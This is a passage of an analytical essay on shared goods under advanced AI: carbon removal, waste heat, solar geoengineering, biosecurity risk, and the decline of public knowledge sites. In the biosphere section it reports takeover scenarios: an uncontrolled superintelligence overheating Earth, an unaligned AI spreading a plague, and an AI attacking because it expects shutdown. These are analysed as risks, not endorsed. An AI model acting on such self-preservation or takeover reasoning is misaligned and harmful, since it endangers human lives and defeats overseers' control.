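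Removal also has physical limits. Sabine Fuss, who co-wrote the assessment, told journalists that conservative estimates put the potential of individual methods at around 1 Gt a year. Four methods at full potential would give the group its extra 4 Gt, but those estimates put 36 Gt far out of reach, however much the group is willing to pay. Direct air capture could perhaps go further, but at about 8 gigajoules a tonne, typical of current designs, removing 36 Gt a year would take some 9 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts), nearly half of all the energy people use today.

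Advanced AI could change this. If robots built the plants cheaply and the price fell to $50 a tonne, cancelling the whole world's emissions would cost the group $1.8 trillion a year, or 15% of its income. A group that expects this may be tempted to wait until it is richer and the machines are better, but removal does not undo everything. Forster and colleagues note that the effects of removal mirror those of emission fairly well for small amounts and less well for large ones. According to Allan and colleagues, the rise in sea level would take centuries to millennia to reverse even if people removed far more carbon dioxide than they emitted, so a group that waited until 2060 could not then use its money to restore the old coastline.

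Countries' plans also suggest some reluctance to pay. Carbon Brief's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world* reports that removal would have to grow to 8.75 Gt a year by 2050 to limit warming to 1.5 °C, and that national plans fall more than 5 Gt short. Among private buyers, Microsoft alone accounts for most of the volume under contract in cCarbon's figures, which fits Olson's expectation that one large party will provide most of a shared good.

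A group might do better by making clean energy cheaper. Avoided emissions follow the sum rule, but a cheaper solar panel design is closer to a best-shot good, because everyone can use it and each buyer then cuts emissions out of self-interest. CSIRO reports that the emissions avoided by solar power, wind power and electric vehicles will grow by about 0.5 Gt in 2026, enough to offset around two thirds of the growth in emissions from rising demand. Spending a tenth of the world's wealth on research could plausibly avert much more than a tenth of the warming, although nobody can predict how much.

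### What AI adds at present

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's consumption, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). The agency's central projection for 2030 was about 945 TWh, a little under 3%. BusinessGreen's *Electricity use from AI data centres surged 50 per cent in 2025* describes a later report in which the agency found that electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025 and still expected total data-centre demand to double by 2030.

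AI's present contribution to climate change is small. In the IEA's 2024 estimate, generating electricity for all data centres released about 180 Mt of carbon dioxide, about 0.4% of world emissions. That figure covers email, films and bank records as well as AI. The IEA expected data-centre emissions to peak at about 320 Mt a year around 2030. If they stayed at that level for 25 years, they would total 8 Gt and warm the world by less than 0.004 °C.

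The effect is more visible where the data centres are. US greenhouse gas emissions rose by 2.4% in 2025 after two years of decline, according to an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group cited in Energy Connects' *Data Centers and Coal Helped Drive Up US Emissions in 2025* (2026). Data centres were only part of the cause. A cold winter also raised demand for heating, and coal generation rose by 13%. But one of Rhodium's analysts attributed the 3.8% rise in power-sector emissions to data centres, cryptocurrency mining and other large customers, Digital Journal reported.

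AI may also reduce emissions by running power grids more efficiently, finding methane leaks or cutting fuel use in transport. The IEA estimated that wide use of existing applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035. *Green and intelligent* (2025), by Nicholas Stern, Mattia Romani and colleagues, puts the possible saving from power, food and cars at 3.2 to 5.4 Gt of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035. Even the IEA's figure, about 1.4 Gt, is several times what it expects data centres to emit.

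However, the emissions from AI are more certain than the emissions savings. A data centre's emissions follow from its electricity use, while the savings depend on grid operators, farmers and drivers adopting the tools. Some of the savings would also disappear if lower costs led people to drive or heat their homes more. AI that reduces a factory's fuel use can also help an oil company find more oil.

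### Very fast growth and waste heat

A much larger worry is that AI could make the whole economy grow very fast. If AI and robots can do nearly all physical and mental work, factories can build more factories without waiting for more workers. *The Industrial Explosion* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) suggests that a fully automated industry might at first double its output in about a year, and then speed up. This forecast is speculative, but if output rose tenfold on today's mix of fuels, the world would emit 1,000 Gt in two and a half years instead of 25.

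Such an economy might run on clean power, since carbon dioxide comes from particular fuels. But almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and this is true of nuclear fission and fusion too. Human energy use is about 20 TW. Spread over the Earth's surface of 510 million square kilometres, it gives:

20 TW ÷ 510 million km² ≈ 0.04 watts per square metre

The waste heat from energy use is tiny at present. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre, roughly a hundred times as much. So if energy use grew a hundredfold, to 2,000 TW, the waste heat alone would warm the planet about as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's best estimate of that warming is 3 °C in the long run.

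At ordinary growth rates, this is a problem for the distant future. World energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025, according to The Standard's *US leads global CO2 emissions increase in 2025 report finds* (2026). At that pace, a hundredfold increase would take about 270 years. If energy use doubled every year, the same increase would take less than seven years. The oceans would delay the full warming by decades but would not prevent it.

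The amount of heat added depends on the energy source. A solar panel mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so it adds heat only to the extent that it is darker than what it covers. But at 20% efficiency and average sunshine, 2,000 TW of solar electricity would need about 50 million square kilometres of panels, equal to a third of all the land on Earth. Putting the power stations and computers in orbit would save that land and let the heat radiate straight into space, but beaming the power down would add heat at the ground again.

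Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead an AI safety organisation, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence that did not care about people might keep building power plants and computers until their waste heat made the Earth too hot for humans to survive. Their scenario involves an AI that nobody controls, but the physics would be the same if every AI were loyal to its owner. Suppose that ten equal groups each have a loyal AI and increase their energy use a hundredfold. Each group still has a tenth of the world's resources, but they all experience 3 °C of extra warming. If one group stays at today's level of energy use, the extra heat is still about 3.5 watts per square metre.

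This is a nearly pure case of the share argument's difficulty, but there are reasons to doubt that things would go so far. Carbon dioxide lingers for centuries, but waste heat stops when the energy use stops, so groups that agreed late could still prevent most of the harm. They would also be enormously richer and would presumably want to avoid dangerous heat. The main question is whether they could agree while growth was fast, when a few years' delay might matter a great deal. If they couldn't, they might try to cool the planet by other means.

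### Solar geoengineering and the free-driver problem

Solar geoengineering means reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. The most studied version would use aircraft to spread tiny reflective particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. Volcanoes show that such particles cool the planet. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, its sulphur cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so.

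It would also be cheap. *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years of deployment* (Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner, 2018) estimates an average cost of about $2.25 billion a year for a programme that starts small and grows steadily. *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (Smith, 2020) puts the cost at about $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided. At that rate, cancelling the 0.45 °C in the example above would cost about $8 billion a year. The group with a tenth of world output could pay this with 0.07% of its income, and a group a hundredth of its size with 7%.

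When cooling costs almost nothing and parties disagree about how much they want, whoever wants the most gets to choose for everyone. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, called this the "free-driver" problem, the reverse of the usual free-rider problem.

Suppose, for example, that ten groups want different amounts of cooling: 0.1 °C, 0.2 °C and so on up to 1 °C. Each group adds cooling until the total reaches the amount it wants, so the last group brings the total cooling to 1 °C by itself. Nobody can reverse it. If each group's loss is the square of the gap between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets, the total loss is 2.85. A compromise at 0.55 °C would reduce that loss to 0.83.

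Total losses would have been even higher, at 3.85, with no cooling at all, so the free driver in this example does the world as a whole some good. But the four groups that wanted the least cooling end up worse off than if nobody had done anything. Each may still own its full tenth of the world's resources and could even afford the technology many times over, but that doesn't help a group that wants less cooling.

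The choice involves more than temperature. Particles in the stratosphere could alter rainfall, including the monsoons that billions of people rely on, and would leave the oceans as acidic as before. They also fall out within a year or two, so somebody has to keep replacing them. If a programme had offset a large amount of warming and then stopped, most of that warming would arrive within a decade or two. That is far faster than people or ecosystems could adapt, so whoever started a programme would make everyone else depend on it continuing.

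Weitzman's remedy was to require a supermajority vote of countries to increase the cooling. The size of the majority would depend on how much worse too much cooling is than too little. In *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation* (2013), Katharine Ricke, Juan Moreno-Cruz and Ken Caldeira found that a coalition just powerful enough to set the temperature has a reason to keep other countries out, because each new member would want a say in where to set it. With climate treaties, the difficulty is usually getting countries to join.

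The free-driver story probably exaggerates what a small party could get away with. Smith and Wagner's programme needs about 4,000 flights in its first year and more than 60,000 in its fifteenth, using aircraft that nobody has built yet, and they concluded that no one could keep it secret. A large country that objected could threaten sanctions or shoot down the planes. It might also release a strong greenhouse gas to cancel the cooling, though this could leave both sides worse off. Whoever sets the temperature must therefore be able to defend the programme as well as pay for it, and a large share of resources helps with defence. A group with most of the world's power could probably forbid geoengineering, while one with a tenth could do so only if it had allies or frightening weapons.

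Private companies and governments are already working on ways to cool the climate. In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for this research, including small outdoor experiments. In October 2025 Stardust, a start-up developing its own reflective particles, said it had raised $60 million from investors. The US states of Tennessee and Florida have banned releasing such particles, but their laws apply only to their own skies and would not keep out particles released over another country.

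## A safe biosphere

Cooling the planet in secret would mean hiding thousands of flights, but a new disease can spread widely from a small release because it copies itself. Covid-19 must have started with a handful of infections, whatever their origin, and the World Health Organization estimates that it led to about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021. The damage from a release therefore depends little on the resources of whoever caused it. Safety from such releases is a shared good that depends heavily on the least careful party able to cause one.

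### How separate risks combine

Suppose that ten groups run biological laboratories, and that each has a 1% chance every year of causing a catastrophic release, by accident or on purpose. If the risks are independent, the world gets through the year only if all ten groups do, so the chance of a catastrophe is:

1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> = 9.6%

Now one group cuts its own risk to zero:

1 − 0.99<sup>9</sup> = 8.6%

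The careful group still faces nine tenths of the original danger. Its perfect care increases the average time before the first catastrophe from about ten and a half years to eleven and a half.

So far this resembles the climate, where a group with a tenth of the emissions can do a tenth of the job. The resemblance ends when the groups differ. If nine groups run a risk of 0.1% each and the tenth runs 10%, it matters a great deal who improves:

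| What changes | Yearly chance of a catastrophic release |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.8% |
| One careful group cuts its risk from 0.1% to zero | 10.7% |
| The careless group cuts its risk from 10% to 0.1% | 1.0% |

By eliminating its own risk, the careful group lowers the overall risk of a release by less than 0.1 percentage points. Every group's risk adds to the total, so the weakest-link rule doesn't strictly apply, but with one group this careless the result is nearly the same. The careless group may be the poorest of the ten. A small economy limits how much carbon dioxide a group can emit, but a small share of the world's wealth doesn't similarly limit a group's share of the release risk.

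The groups also have too little reason to be careful. Suppose each of them would lose 100 units in a release. In the first example, a group that eliminates its own 1% risk saves itself about 0.9 units a year on average and saves the ten groups together about 9. If it considers only its own interests, it will refuse to spend 2 units a year on a containment system that would save the ten groups about 9.

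The total risk also depends on the number of parties. A thousand laboratories, each with a yearly risk of 0.01%, would have a combined yearly risk of 9.5%. A world with a hundred times as many laboratories, each a hundred times safer, is therefore about as dangerous as before.

These percentages are only illustrations, because nobody knows the real ones. But pathogens do escape from laboratories. In 1978 a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. The following year, anthrax from a Soviet military plant killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, and in 2003 and 2004 the SARS virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. None of these leaks started a pandemic. A history of laboratory leaks in the medical journal *BMJ*, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, calls them "not uncommon".

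### A trial with 153 novices

AI could raise the risk by helping people who want to make a dangerous pathogen but lack the skill. The largest public experiment on this question had a mostly reassuring but weak result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy, and received goals but no instructions. 76 participants were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

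Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI having cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

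The finer measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, which suggests that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups nonetheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

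Whether future models will help more depends partly on why AI helped so little. If the main obstacle is hands-on skill, which people learn by watching and practising, a chatbot with better answers may not change much. But researchers from SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, as Homeland Security Newswire reports. Incorrect advice could become less of an obstacle with every new model.

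The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. The participants were novices, so the trial doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who are better at spotting its mistakes. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Later models are stronger in some respects, though the UK's AI Security Institute found that they still struggled to design a plasmid (a small loop of DNA) from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

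In the ten-group example, multiplying every group's risk by 1.4 would raise the yearly total from 9.6% to about 13%. Doubling the number of groups capable of a release would raise it to 18%. The number of additional people AI makes capable may therefore matter more than how much it helps each of them, and a trial in which so few people finished provides little evidence about that number.

### What developers conclude about their own models

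AI companies also test their models for dangerous biological abilities before release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, describes CB-2 as the point where a well-resourced team can use a model in place of the extremely specialised expertise that such a weapon requires.

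In the summary of its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic (2026) treats the model as having CB-1 abilities but concludes that it has not reached CB-2. The CB-1 classification is a precaution. Anthropic admitted when discussing another recent model, Claude Mythos 5.1, that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1. The classification therefore does not really conflict with the trial, in which older models gave ordinary novices little measurable help.

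The second half rests largely on the judgement of experts who tried to get dangerous work out of the model. They found that Opus 5.5 struggled to come up with new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts, and made errors that non-experts failed to notice. These weaknesses may provide only a thin margin of safety. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for two earlier models, called the same conclusion "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

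MCNAIR pointed out that these findings depend heavily on tests that people have to run by hand. Outsiders can't easily repeat such tests. The findings also come from the company that sells the model, and they apply to one model at a time. Separately, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialised AI design tools to write complete viral genomes, and 16 of the designs produced working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses infect bacteria, not humans, as RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) points out, but the models that design them can be small and cheap by AI industry standards.

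Anthropic puts filters on its models to block dangerous requests. But an attacker can use whichever capable model has the weakest protection, so safeguards at nine companies may only delay an attack until a tenth company with weaker safeguards builds a capable model. For now the danger is that people will misuse AI. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own.

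### Mirror life

Most pathogens can infect only certain hosts. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might not have this limit. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both.

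Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check recognise their hosts in the same way. Adamala and her colleagues concluded that a mirror bacterium could evade many of these defences. It might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and water with few natural enemies. The size of the release would hardly matter, because a single cell that divided once a day without hindrance would have about a million billion descendants after 50 days. A group that held a tenth of the world's land could not keep the bacteria out of it.

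Much of this remains uncertain. A mirror bacterium might starve because most food in nature has the wrong handedness for it, although the *Science* article argues that there are enough nutrients with no handedness to sustain it. Nobody has made such an organism, and the scientists thought it was at least a decade away. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who works on mirror molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that people should distinguish useful research on these molecules from the distant prospect of mirror life. Mirror molecules could serve as long-lasting drugs, and chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell.

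Because of that distinction, an agreement would require unusually little sacrifice, since no country or company would have to give up anything it already has. Some of the scientists who signed the warning, including Adamala, had wanted to build mirror cells and gave up the idea. Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 to discuss where to draw the line, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. For now, building mirror cells is so difficult that only a few well-funded laboratories could attempt it, few enough for governments to monitor. If AI makes the work much easier, governments will have to monitor many more laboratories.

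### Fragile humans and reckless opponents

Two of the eleven exceptions Christiano listed to his strategy-stealing assumption bear directly on biology. One is the fourth, human fragility. Unlike an AI system in a data centre, people need air, food and freedom from disease. An unaligned AI could spread a plague without endangering itself, and the humans' AI systems would gain nothing by copying this strategy, because their opponent has no body to infect. This breaks the symmetry on which the argument depends, which is why Greenblatt's defence of the share argument assumed that humans were physically robust against bioweapons.

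An AI that depended on people to run its power stations and chip factories would have a strong reason not to kill them. But that reason disappears once robots can do the work.

Christiano's eighth exception is recklessness. A party willing to risk destroying everyone can use strategies that a cautious party must refuse, and so may gain influence at the cautious party's expense. He thought this a minor problem because it seemed much easier to kill everyone on purpose than by accident. If so, a reckless party that merely tolerates the risk would add little to the danger from someone who wants everyone dead. A commenter on his essay noted that some people might want this, for instance to end suffering. Christiano agreed that such people would have an advantage, and that this advantage might deserve a separate place on the list.

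His reasoning is fairly convincing about extinction. Mirror life may be an exception, because a self-spreading organism does the same damage whether or not anyone meant to release it. His reasoning is less reassuring about smaller disasters. An accident that killed a tenth of humanity could leave every group's share of influence unchanged. Careless people also far outnumber those who want to kill everyone. And an AI system might attack even with poor odds. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a system that expects its developer to shut it down or delete it has little to lose from an attack that will probably fail.

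*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, asks whether the first people to build a safe AGI could use it to protect everyone from dangerous ones that less careful people build later. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Byrnes was pessimistic, partly because destroying things is often easier than protecting them. Defenders also face constraints that an out-of-control AI does not. They want to keep people alive, obey the law and leave other people's property alone, and their human overseers may be slow to trust an AI's advice. Stopping a dangerous AI in time might require them to search other people's laboratories and data centres, which responsible people hesitate to do.

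As in Varian's contest, much depends on the resources needed to defend compared with those needed to attack. If blocking an attack takes 200 times the resources of mounting it, a coalition with 99% of the world's resources cannot reliably block one that an opponent with 1% can mount. If the ratio is 20, the coalition can easily block it. Byrnes's pessimism is therefore least warranted where defenders have time to lower the ratio before an attack.

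### Defences that one group can supply

*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* sets out the hopeful case. Regulating every machine that can make DNA is hard, but if everyone has ready access to vaccines and treatments, a successful pandemic becomes much harder to cause, and safety depends less on the least careful person. It also cites the opposing view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thinks attack is easier than defence in biology because a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for enormous numbers of people very quickly.

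Inventing a vaccine is close to a best-shot good, so one rich group can do it for the whole world. Britain, with less than 1% of the world's people, has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, Hindustan Times reports. Part of the lab's job is to speed up work on medicines and vaccines, which is crucial in a pandemic. The coronavirus had spread around the world long before Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine in 2020, 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

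Inventing a vaccine does not stop an epidemic unless enough people receive it. If each infected person infects three others, a vaccine that blocks all transmission must reach two thirds of the population before the outbreak shrinks. If only one group, with a tenth of the world's people, vaccinates itself, each infected person still infects 2.7 others on average, and the disease keeps spreading elsewhere. The group's members are safe from this disease, though, so part of the benefit is private.

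Disinfecting the air works in a similar way. Filters and certain ultraviolet lamps can remove or inactivate germs in occupied rooms, even ones nobody has identified yet. If they prevented 70% of infections everywhere, the average number of people each case infects would fall from 3 to 0.9 and the outbreak would die out. If one group installed them only in buildings where a tenth of all infections occur, the average would fall to about 2.8. A rich group could also pay to install them in other people's buildings if the owners agreed.

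Screening DNA orders depends much more on the weakest participant. Companies that make DNA for researchers can check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous pathogen and has a legitimate use for it. But if nine companies out of ten do this, a determined attacker will look for the tenth. One group can supply the software for everybody, and two non-profits, SecureDNA and IBBIS, already offer free screening tools, but a supplier cannot make everybody use them. A large customer has more leverage, because it can refuse to buy from companies that don't screen. Governments can also pass laws, and the United States has recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Homeland Security Newswire, citing *Science*, describes biosecurity experts' response to the rules as tempered praise.

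A group can achieve early detection only partly on its own. It can look for unfamiliar genetic sequences in its own sewage and in the waste water of arriving aircraft, then publish what it finds for everyone's benefit. If infections double every three days, raising the alarm three weeks earlier means acting when there are 128 times fewer cases. But an outbreak can grow for weeks in a place where nobody is looking, so a group that wants the earliest warning has to pay for monitoring in poorer countries as well as its own. Better tools may make that cheaper. The start-up Radical Numerics claims that its AI model can recognise both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection.

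Several imperfect defences can together provide good protection. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. If each layer stopped only 30% of attempts, and the layers failed independently, about 4% of attempts would get through all nine. Real layers are unlikely to fail independently, since an attacker skilled enough to evade one can probably evade others.

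The same analysis concludes that cutting off information and materials may be enough to block a lone attacker, but that governments mostly have to deter a state programme. A large share of the world's resources helps most with deterrence, because it pays for credible threats. Deterrence also requires knowing who was responsible, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American expert group, warns that AI could help design agents that escape existing methods of tracing them. Threats do little to prevent accidents, or to deter people who are willing to die along with everyone else.

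## A healthy information ecosystem

A vaccine that has to reach two thirds of the population to stop an epidemic will fail if half the population refuses it because of a false rumour. Even if the group that paid for the vaccine knows the rumour is false, that knowledge won't stop the epidemic. To that extent, what other people know and believe is a shared good. The term "a healthy information ecosystem" loosely covers three parts of this good, and a group can secure some of them for itself much more easily than others.

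One part of a healthy information ecosystem is the stock of open knowledge, such as encyclopaedias, manuals and answered questions. A paywall can partly protect this stock by turning it into a club good that members pay to maintain.

Reliable signals are harder to buy. A photograph, restaurant review or citation is informative only if most others of its kind are genuine. A group can pay experts to check the ones it cares about, but it cannot by itself restore juries' trust in photographs.

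Accurate beliefs are hardest to secure among the people with whom the group votes and trades. A depositor who knows that a rumour about her bank is false should still withdraw her money if she expects the other depositors to believe it, because even a sound bank can fail when everyone withdraws at once. She already has good information, and she would be helped by the others having it too.

### Private answers and the public archive

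Programmers used to get help by describing their bugs publicly on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, where the answers stayed online for others with the same bug. The archive was largely a by-product of people solving their own problems, so its growth didn't depend on the askers' generosity. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, the exchange stays on the AI company's servers and doesn't add to the public archive.

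del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, measured the early effect. They compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were its Russian-language version and a Chinese equivalent, because OpenAI does not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The others were mathematics forums, because the ChatGPT of the time was bad at mathematics. Six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites, and the average reduction over the six months was 15%. The true effect was probably larger, since some people on the comparison sites used ChatGPT too. Votes on posts hardly changed, and experts cut back about as much as beginners, so ChatGPT was not just clearing away bad questions.

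People asked 1.34 million questions on Stack Overflow in 2022, 790,000 in 2023, 400,000 in 2024 and 109,000 in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), which uses the site's public database. They asked 1,442 in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, the busiest month.

AI is only part of the explanation. The number of questions per year had already fallen from 2.18 million in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022, and Techzine cites hostile moderators as another cause. But users had complained about the moderators for years while the site still received more than a million questions annually, so moderation alone can hardly explain a further fall of 92% in three years.

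Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied which questions disappeared first. They used an AI system to grade 54,600 sampled questions from 2020 to 2025, mainly to track those about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Common topics also lost ground to rare ones. Han and colleagues conclude that complex and less common knowledge persists, but it has persisted only as a share of a much smaller total. If the whole site followed the same pattern, advanced questions fell from about 200,000 in 2022 to fewer than 60,000 in 2025.

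The loss to the world is harder to judge. The site's 24 million old questions and 36 million old answers are still online, and repeated basic questions, such as how a loop works, added nothing to them. Many people also now get better help, and get it immediately. But software changes, so an archive with few new entries becomes increasingly outdated. The conversations that could have updated it belong to AI companies. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, a company that learns from its users' private questions gains an advantage over competitors, who can no longer find such questions in public. *Coding Alone?* reports a related change on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. People's output there has become less closely tied to their participation in public reviews and comments.

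Wikipedia has suffered much less. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs it, reported that human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier, according to Pew Research Center. The foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026) confirms a decline but gives no figure, because many bots now pass for people. The foundation has become better at spotting them, which lowers its count of human readers even if no reader has left. It cannot recount older views because it deletes detailed logs after about 90 days to protect readers' privacy.

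The AI summaries above Google's search results are one cause of the decline. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates their effect by comparing how much search traffic the same Wikipedia articles receive in different languages. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that the University of Washington estimate is a loss of about 5% of visits from search. Google disputes the measure.

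Losing readers matters because some of them would have become editors or donors. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Global Trends 2026* reports that the number of active editors is still falling and that new accounts have fallen steeply, although editing has grown on its collections of images and structured data. AI companies also now pay doctors, scientists and lawyers to train their models, while Wikipedia does not pay experts. But the evidence that AI has driven editors away is weak. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that earlier studies found mixed effects on Wikipedia's readership and only muted effects on editing.

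Some owners have responded by charging for access. PPC Land reports that Reddit, a discussion site, earned $36 million in one quarter from licensing its data. Reddit has also sued Anthropic for allegedly training on its content without permission. Stack Overflow has less bargaining power because its contributors published under licences that let others reuse their posts. Charging can keep people producing knowledge, but it also shuts out readers whom the publisher could have served at no extra cost.

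A rich group could instead keep knowledge open for everybody. The Wikimedia Foundation spends roughly $200 million a year, and a group with a tenth of world output, $12 trillion, could pay for that 60,000 times over. The foundation's spending doesn't include the work of the volunteers who write the articles, but even if replacing it cost a hundred times the foundation's budget, the group would spend less than 0.2% of its income. Like vaccine research, open knowledge is something that such a group could probably secure alone.

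### Forgery and the liar's dividend

Suppose people publish 1,000 genuine photographs of official wrongdoing in a year, and forgers add 10 fakes that viewers cannot tell from the rest. A viewer can be 99% confident in any one photograph. If forgery becomes easy enough that forgers add 1,000 fakes instead of 10, that confidence should fall to 50%, even though the genuine photographs have not changed. If ten groups each produce a tenth of the fakes and one group stops, confidence rises only to 53%.

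The group can do more for itself by buying software that catches 90% of fakes and never rejects a genuine photograph. Only 100 fakes then get past the software, so the group's members can be 91% confident in a photograph that passes. Voters and jurors who do not have the software, or do not trust it, can still be only 50% confident.

Suppose that one of the genuine photographs shows an official taking a bribe. If 99% of such pictures are real, his claim that this one is fake sounds desperate, but if half are fake, it seems as likely to be true as not. The official therefore benefits from other people's forgeries. Two American law professors, Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, named this advantage the liar's dividend.

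In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling reports of real scandals misinformation. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw a report of a real political scandal, followed by a response the researchers had written for the politician. When the report was in writing, the false denial won the politician more support than apologising or staying silent, across party lines. When participants saw the scandal on video, the denial mostly failed. The false denials did not reduce participants' trust in the media in general.

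The surveys could not include the responses that journalists and opponents usually make to a denial in a real scandal. They also took place before anyone could make convincing video cheaply with AI. People may have believed the videos because they thought video was hard to fake, in which case the protection will weaken as they learn otherwise.

Courts can still investigate whether a recording is genuine when ordinary viewers cannot. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers in a lawsuit over a fatal crash declined to confirm that recordings of Elon Musk praising the company's driver-assistance system were genuine, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes (realistic AI forgeries). The judge rejected the argument and proposed that Musk answer questions under oath about what he had said. But such checks take time. The same year, a New York judge fined lawyers who had filed a brief citing court decisions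 that ChatGPT had invented. Judges now have more reason to look up every case in a brief, even when the lawyers who filed it are honest.

One remedy is for cameras to attach a cryptographic signature, a code that shows which device took a picture and whether anyone has altered it since. If a tenth of the 1,000 genuine photographs carry signatures that nobody can fake, viewers can trust those 100. The other 900 are still mixed with 1,000 fakes, so an unsigned photograph has a 47% chance of being genuine. If 95% of genuine photographs carry signatures, only 50 genuine ones remain among the 1,000 unsigned fakes, and viewers can safely ignore nearly all unsigned pictures, though they will then also ignore a genuine picture of a massacre taken with an old phone. A group can make its own photographs credible by buying cameras that sign them, but to make forgery harmless it would have to get almost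 everyone to use such cameras.

Websites can also add corrections that everyone sees. On the social network X, users propose notes about misleading posts, and the site displays a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Isaac Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a note cut later reposts by nearly half. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%, because most reposts came before the note appeared. AI-written notes could prevent more reposts by appearing sooner, if enough raters approved them.

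AI fact-checkers had less success in an early trial. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed people political headlines together with ChatGPT's verdicts. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but on average its verdicts did not help people tell true from false. When it wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but that does not make people accept correct verdicts they dislike.

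### Mass persuasion

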